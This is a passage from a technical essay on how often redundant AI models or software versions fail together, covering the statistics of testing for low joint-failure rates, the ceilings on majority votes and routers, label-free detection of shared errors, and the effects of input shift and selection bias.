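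Operiano and colleagues tested only transferred attacks. Their penalty compares gradients without requiring smoothness, much like the version of TRS that scored 0% against direct attacks. An attacker who knew about both ResNet-34 and the evolved network might therefore fool both at once. Shu and colleagues also left this possibility untested for ensembles found by architecture search. They attacked one randomly chosen member and found that the whole ensemble was more accurate than that member, but an attacker who can read one member's weights can probably read the others' too.

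A search for a voting system would need to attack each candidate group as a whole and count how often a majority fails. Running a strong attack adds to the compute needed to train every candidate. Using a weak attack to save compute would be risky, because the search might then favour architectures that mask their gradients instead of ones that resist attack.

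## What testing can establish about shared failures

A developer who has selected or bred versions that rarely fail together on a test set needs to know how often they will fail together in use. Testing them on a random sample of the inputs the system will receive puts an upper limit on that rate, but the limit is loose unless the sample is very large. The limit doesn't hold if the inputs later change, if an attacker chooses them, or if the developer used the same sample to select or breed the versions.

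### How many tests a low rate takes

Suppose two versions fail together on a share p of all inputs. The probability that n random tests include no joint failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A developer who runs n tests and finds no joint failure can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. One joint failure raises this limit to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

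Showing that models fail together at most 1% of the time takes 300 tests without a joint failure, and showing a limit of one in a million takes three million. Every test needs a known right answer. Even if no two models had ever failed together, the 305 questions on Colombian law could not have established a joint failure rate below about 1%, and Machida's 10,000 digits could not have established one below 0.03%.

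If two versions failed independently, far fewer tests would be enough. About 3,000 failure-free tests of each version limit its failure rate to one in a thousand, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. Without independence, the developer could try to measure how often version B fails on the inputs where version A fails. But limiting that share to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such inputs, and if A fails once in a thousand inputs, finding them takes about three million tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue more generally, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, that measuring the dependence between versions leads back to the problem of testing the whole system.

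*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) shows that a long test can easily miss shared failures. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A test lasting a hundred years would have a 92% chance of finding no joint failure. A developer who then assumed independence would estimate that a three-version system fails three times in ten billion hours, which is more than 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute independence, as Knight and Leveson's did, but cannot establish it at very low failure rates.

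Computers have since made it much easier to run millions of tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but add that doubts then shift to the testing software and the source of the right answers. For AI models, the right answers are usually harder to obtain than the software. In the Launch Interceptor experiments, a reference program could generate them, but no program can reliably label photographs or legal questions. If one label in a thousand is wrong, a test with three million inputs will record about 3,000 joint failures on inputs that both versions got right.

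The test cases must also be sampled independently. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces three million in 28 hours of driving, but neighbouring pictures are almost identical, so these pictures provide much less evidence than three million unrelated scenes.

### Evidence from outside the test

Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper was about requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. They calculated what an observer with no prior opinion should believe about a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours is

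t₀/(t₀ + t)

so the chance of surviving another period as long as the test is 50%. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would need to have watched the system for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Confidence gained elsewhere can shorten the test, but most of the final confidence must then come from those other sources. In one example, a system has run without failure for a thousand hours, and the observer wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million more. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at about 46% before the test began.

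A development method's past successes justify only modest prior confidence in its next result. If the method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A search program that had produced sufficiently independent versions for ten tasks out of ten would therefore still have about an 8% chance of failing on the eleventh, even if the new task resembled the others. Testing would also have been needed to establish each of the ten successes.

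Littlewood and Strigini argue that the lowest failure rate testing can establish depends on the system and on how much evidence can be collected. They reject other researchers' reading of the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. Supporting a claim of one joint failure in 10,000 inputs takes 30,000 labelled tests, which is expensive for legal questions but feasible for many kinds of images.

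### The same pairs, different votes

Many studies report only the average error correlation between pairs of models. With three or more models, that figure does not determine how often a vote fails. Take three models that each fail on 10% of inputs, with a correlation of 0.3 between every two of them, so that each pair fails together on 3.7% of inputs. Their failures on 1,000 inputs could be arranged in either of these ways:

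| Number of models wrong | Joint failures always involve all three | Joint failures never involve all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 774 | 811 |
| One | 189 (63 for each model) | 78 (26 for each model) |
| Two | 0 | 111 (37 for each pair) |
| Three | 37 | 0 |
| Majority wrong | 37 | 111 |

In both arrangements, each model is wrong 100 times and each pair is wrong together 37 times, so every pairwise measure of error overlap is the same. Yet the majority vote fails on 3.7% of inputs in one arrangement and 11.1% in the other. These are the lowest and highest rates possible with those counts, because the majority vote's error rate equals the sum of the three pairs' co-failure rates minus twice the rate at which all three models fail, and all three can fail together on anywhere from 0 to 3.7% of inputs.

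The vote's error rate, 11.1%, is higher than that of any of its members. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves that a majority vote is wrong at most twice as often as its average member, because at least half the members must be wrong whenever the majority is. The limit is tighter for three models. The three here make 300 errors in total, and each wrong vote requires at least two errors, so the vote can be wrong at most 150 times.

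The arrangement that gives 11.1% is contrived, since real inputs that defeat two models often defeat a third. But the vote's error rate remains uncertain even under Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which versions are separate draws and fail together only because some inputs are harder than others. Both of these patterns of difficulty give a failure rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.3:

| Difficulty of the inputs | Majority of three wrong | Majority of a very large pool wrong |
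|---|---|---|
| 27% of inputs each defeat 37% of models, and the rest defeat none | 8.4% | 0% |
| 3.2% of inputs defeat every model, and the rest each defeat 7% of models | 4.6% | 3.2% |

Under one pattern of shared failures, adding models eventually removes all the vote's errors, but under the other the error rate never falls below 3.2%. A developer can tell the two patterns apart only by counting how often three or more models fail together.

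### A ceiling for votes and routers

Chen proves that, for any pool of three or more models, pairwise figures cannot determine β, the rate at which all of them fail together. A system that returns one of its members' answers, whether it votes or uses a router (a program that picks a model for each question), is wrong whenever every member is wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. A system that combines answers into a new one can exceed this limit. For example, if the true value is 10 and two models answer 8 and 13, their average of 10.5 is close to correct.

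One labelled test set is enough to put limits on β, the rate at which all models fail together. On a set of 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17, or 5.2%. Chen uses the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate a 95% interval for β of 3.0% to 8.1%. There would be less than a 2.5% chance of seeing 17 or more joint failures if β were below 3.0%, or of seeing 17 or fewer if β were above 8.1%.

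| Test | Models | Questions all models failed | 95% interval for β | Measured ceiling | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 3.0–8.1% | 94.8% | 83.6% |
| Contest programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 2.6–17.6% | 92.1% | 82.5% |
| Broad knowledge, multiple choice | 15 | 6 of 200 | 1.1–6.4% | 97.0% | 85.0% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0–3% | 100% | 84.6% |
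| Graduate science, free answers | 18 | 10 of 79 | 6.2–22.0% | 87.3% | 77% (best of 11) |

A developer can use the lower end of the interval to judge whether a voting system could be worth building. In mathematics, β is probably at least 3.0%, so no vote or router over these models can be right more than 97.0% of the time, or gain more than 13.4 points over the best model. If running the extra models costs more than that gain is worth, the developer can drop the idea before building it.

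A system may fall well short of the accuracy it would reach by always picking the right model. On multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right, but a system would still have to pick that model. Chen trained a router on a mix of easier questions, for which a perfect router would have gained 4.4 points. The trained router was right on 90.6% of new questions, while the best single model was right on 90.1%. Three stronger routers did no better, and one of them, a language model given descriptions of every model's strengths, chose the same model every time.

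Marking errors also change the ceiling. In the free-answer science test, five models marked each answer by majority vote. Requiring all five to accept an answer would have raised β from 12.7% to 24.1%, and requiring only one would have lowered it to 3.8%. The mathematics ceiling may be too low for a similar reason, since Liu's vote of four models scored above it on the full problem set.

Estimating β from correlations instead of counting can be very inaccurate. An early version of Chen's analysis used the ordinary error correlation, 0.53, in a bell-curve formula that requires the correlation between hidden scores, 0.78. The formula predicted that all 67 models would fail on 0.16% of the mathematics problems. With the correct correlation, it predicts 2.1%, still less than half the measured rate.

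### Why a lower correlation may barely help

Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted. They tested 15 models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on claims from five collections, including general facts, common misconceptions and film reviews.

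The two-version formula explains most of this, because a new partner changes only the correlation term unless it is also more accurate. Two of the five families contained just one model each, and these two were weaker than average, which made cross-family pairs look worse. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the rates broke down as follows:

| Share of false claims | Same family | Different families |
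|---|---|---|
| Expected if errors were independent | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Added by correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Accepted by both models | 9.8% | 8.9% |

Even if their errors had been uncorrelated, these pairs would still have jointly accepted about 5% of false claims. At error rates this high, a more accurate partner can help as much as a more independent one. Independence matters more when each version fails only once in a thousand inputs, because nearly all joint failures then come from the correlation.

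### Finding shared errors without an answer key

All these measurements need labels, which are scarce once a system is in use. Without knowing any right answers, Gorbett and colleagues can still prove that models share some errors. Their method uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, because each has accepted the false one, even if we don't know which claim that is.

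The share of pairs on which this happens is a lower limit on the rate at which the two models accept the same false claim. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim. The contradictions then prove a shared error rate of at least 6% on these pairs, while the actual rate is 10%. (A developer who wants a limit for other pairs of the same kind must allow for sampling, and six cases in 100 support a limit of only about 2%.)

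In the other four pairs, both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller". Their answers are consistent, so without labels they look the same as the answers of two models that are both right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no number of unlabelled answers can distinguish the two cases without further assumptions. They also prove that, without labels, the only upper limit on shared failures is the share of pairs on which both models accept the same claim. This limit is useless for good models, which should agree on nearly every pair.

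How much the method finds depends on the models. It detected 71% to 98% of the shared errors in the models' direct answers, depending on the collection, partly because the models answered yes too often. After a correction for this bias, it detected 30% to 78%. When Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts from the models' internal activity instead, it detected 5% to 77%. Two models that never contradict themselves would score zero however many errors they shared, so a low score is no evidence of independence.

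The two claims in each pair must contradict each other. "Some birds can fly" and "some birds cannot fly" are both true, so a test that paired them would count two models that rightly accept both as sharing an error. A developer who has a language model write thousands of these pairs would need to check a sample of them by hand.

### When the inputs change

An upper limit on the joint failure rate applies only to the mix of inputs in the test. Suppose one test picture in a thousand was taken at night, and two versions fail together on one night picture in 10,000 and never on a daytime picture. Their joint failure rate is then one in ten million, so three million tests have a 74% chance of finding no joint failure. If they find none, the developer reports a limit of one in a million. If the system is then used where a tenth of the pictures are taken at night, the versions fail together on one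 picture in 100,000, which is ten times the reported limit.

A developer who knows the new mix can calculate separate limits for day and night pictures and weight them by the new proportions. But the three million pictures include only about 3,000 taken at night, which support a limit of one in a thousand for night pictures, or about one in 10,000 for the new mix. To restore the original limit, the developer would have to label many more night pictures.

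A test result may also not apply when the form of the question changes. Chen's limit of about 3% held for multiple-choice science questions but not for free answers, where the measured rate was 12.7%. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to calculate it for one environment from tests in another.

Programs that learn to spot shared errors have the same weakness. Gorbett and colleagues trained one to pick out false claims among those that two models had both accepted. Given a false claim and a true one from a collection it had trained on, it rated the false one more suspicious 82% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and on a collection it had not seen, the program managed about 65%. The contradiction method needs no training, and it can run on live inputs if someone can construct opposing claims for them.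 A rise in contradictions would then be a warning of more shared errors, but a steady count would not rule out an increase.

### Choosing and testing on the same inputs

The 3/n rule assumes that the developer chose the versions before seeing the test results. A search program instead tests many combinations and keeps the one with the fewest joint failures. Suppose a pool offers 501,942 sets of models, as Tieman and Markou's did, and all the models in each set fail together on 2% of inputs. On a test of 300 inputs, a given set has a 0.23% chance of showing no such failure, so on average about 1,170 of the sets would show none. A program that picked one of these and applied the 3/n rule would report a joint failure rate below 1%, when the true rate is 2%.

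A stricter limit on the failure rate can correct for this if the list of candidates is fixed in advance. With K candidates, the limit for whichever one the program picks becomes ln(K/0.05)/n instead of 3/n. Ron and colleagues tested 17,296 triples of programs written by coding agents on a million inputs, and 68% of the triples never failed. A perfect score puts the failure rate below 3 in a million for a triple chosen beforehand, but only below about 13 in a million for one chosen afterwards because of its score. The limit grows slowly with K and is only about 16/n for half a million candidates.

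In evolutionary search and breeding, each generation of models depends on the scores of the last, so the candidates can't be listed in advance. If those scores come from the test set, the simplest remedy is to test the final group once on a second set that the search never used. If the group fails and the developer goes back to improve it, the second set has become part of the search, and the next group needs a third.

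Chen's ceiling is an exception, because selecting models from the pool cannot raise it. If all 67 models fail on a question, so does every smaller group drawn from them. The 97.0% limit for mathematics therefore applies to every possible selection from that pool, including one made using the test questions themselves. The upper end of the interval for β does not apply to every selection, because a smaller group can fail together much more often than the whole pool.

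Testing also has to start again when a version is retrained. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair to a program may introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures can show that it did not. Retraining a neural network can change its answers on inputs far from the ones the developer wanted to fix. If a company updates one of three language models every few months, three million labelled tests of the old combination do not establish the joint failure rate of the new one.
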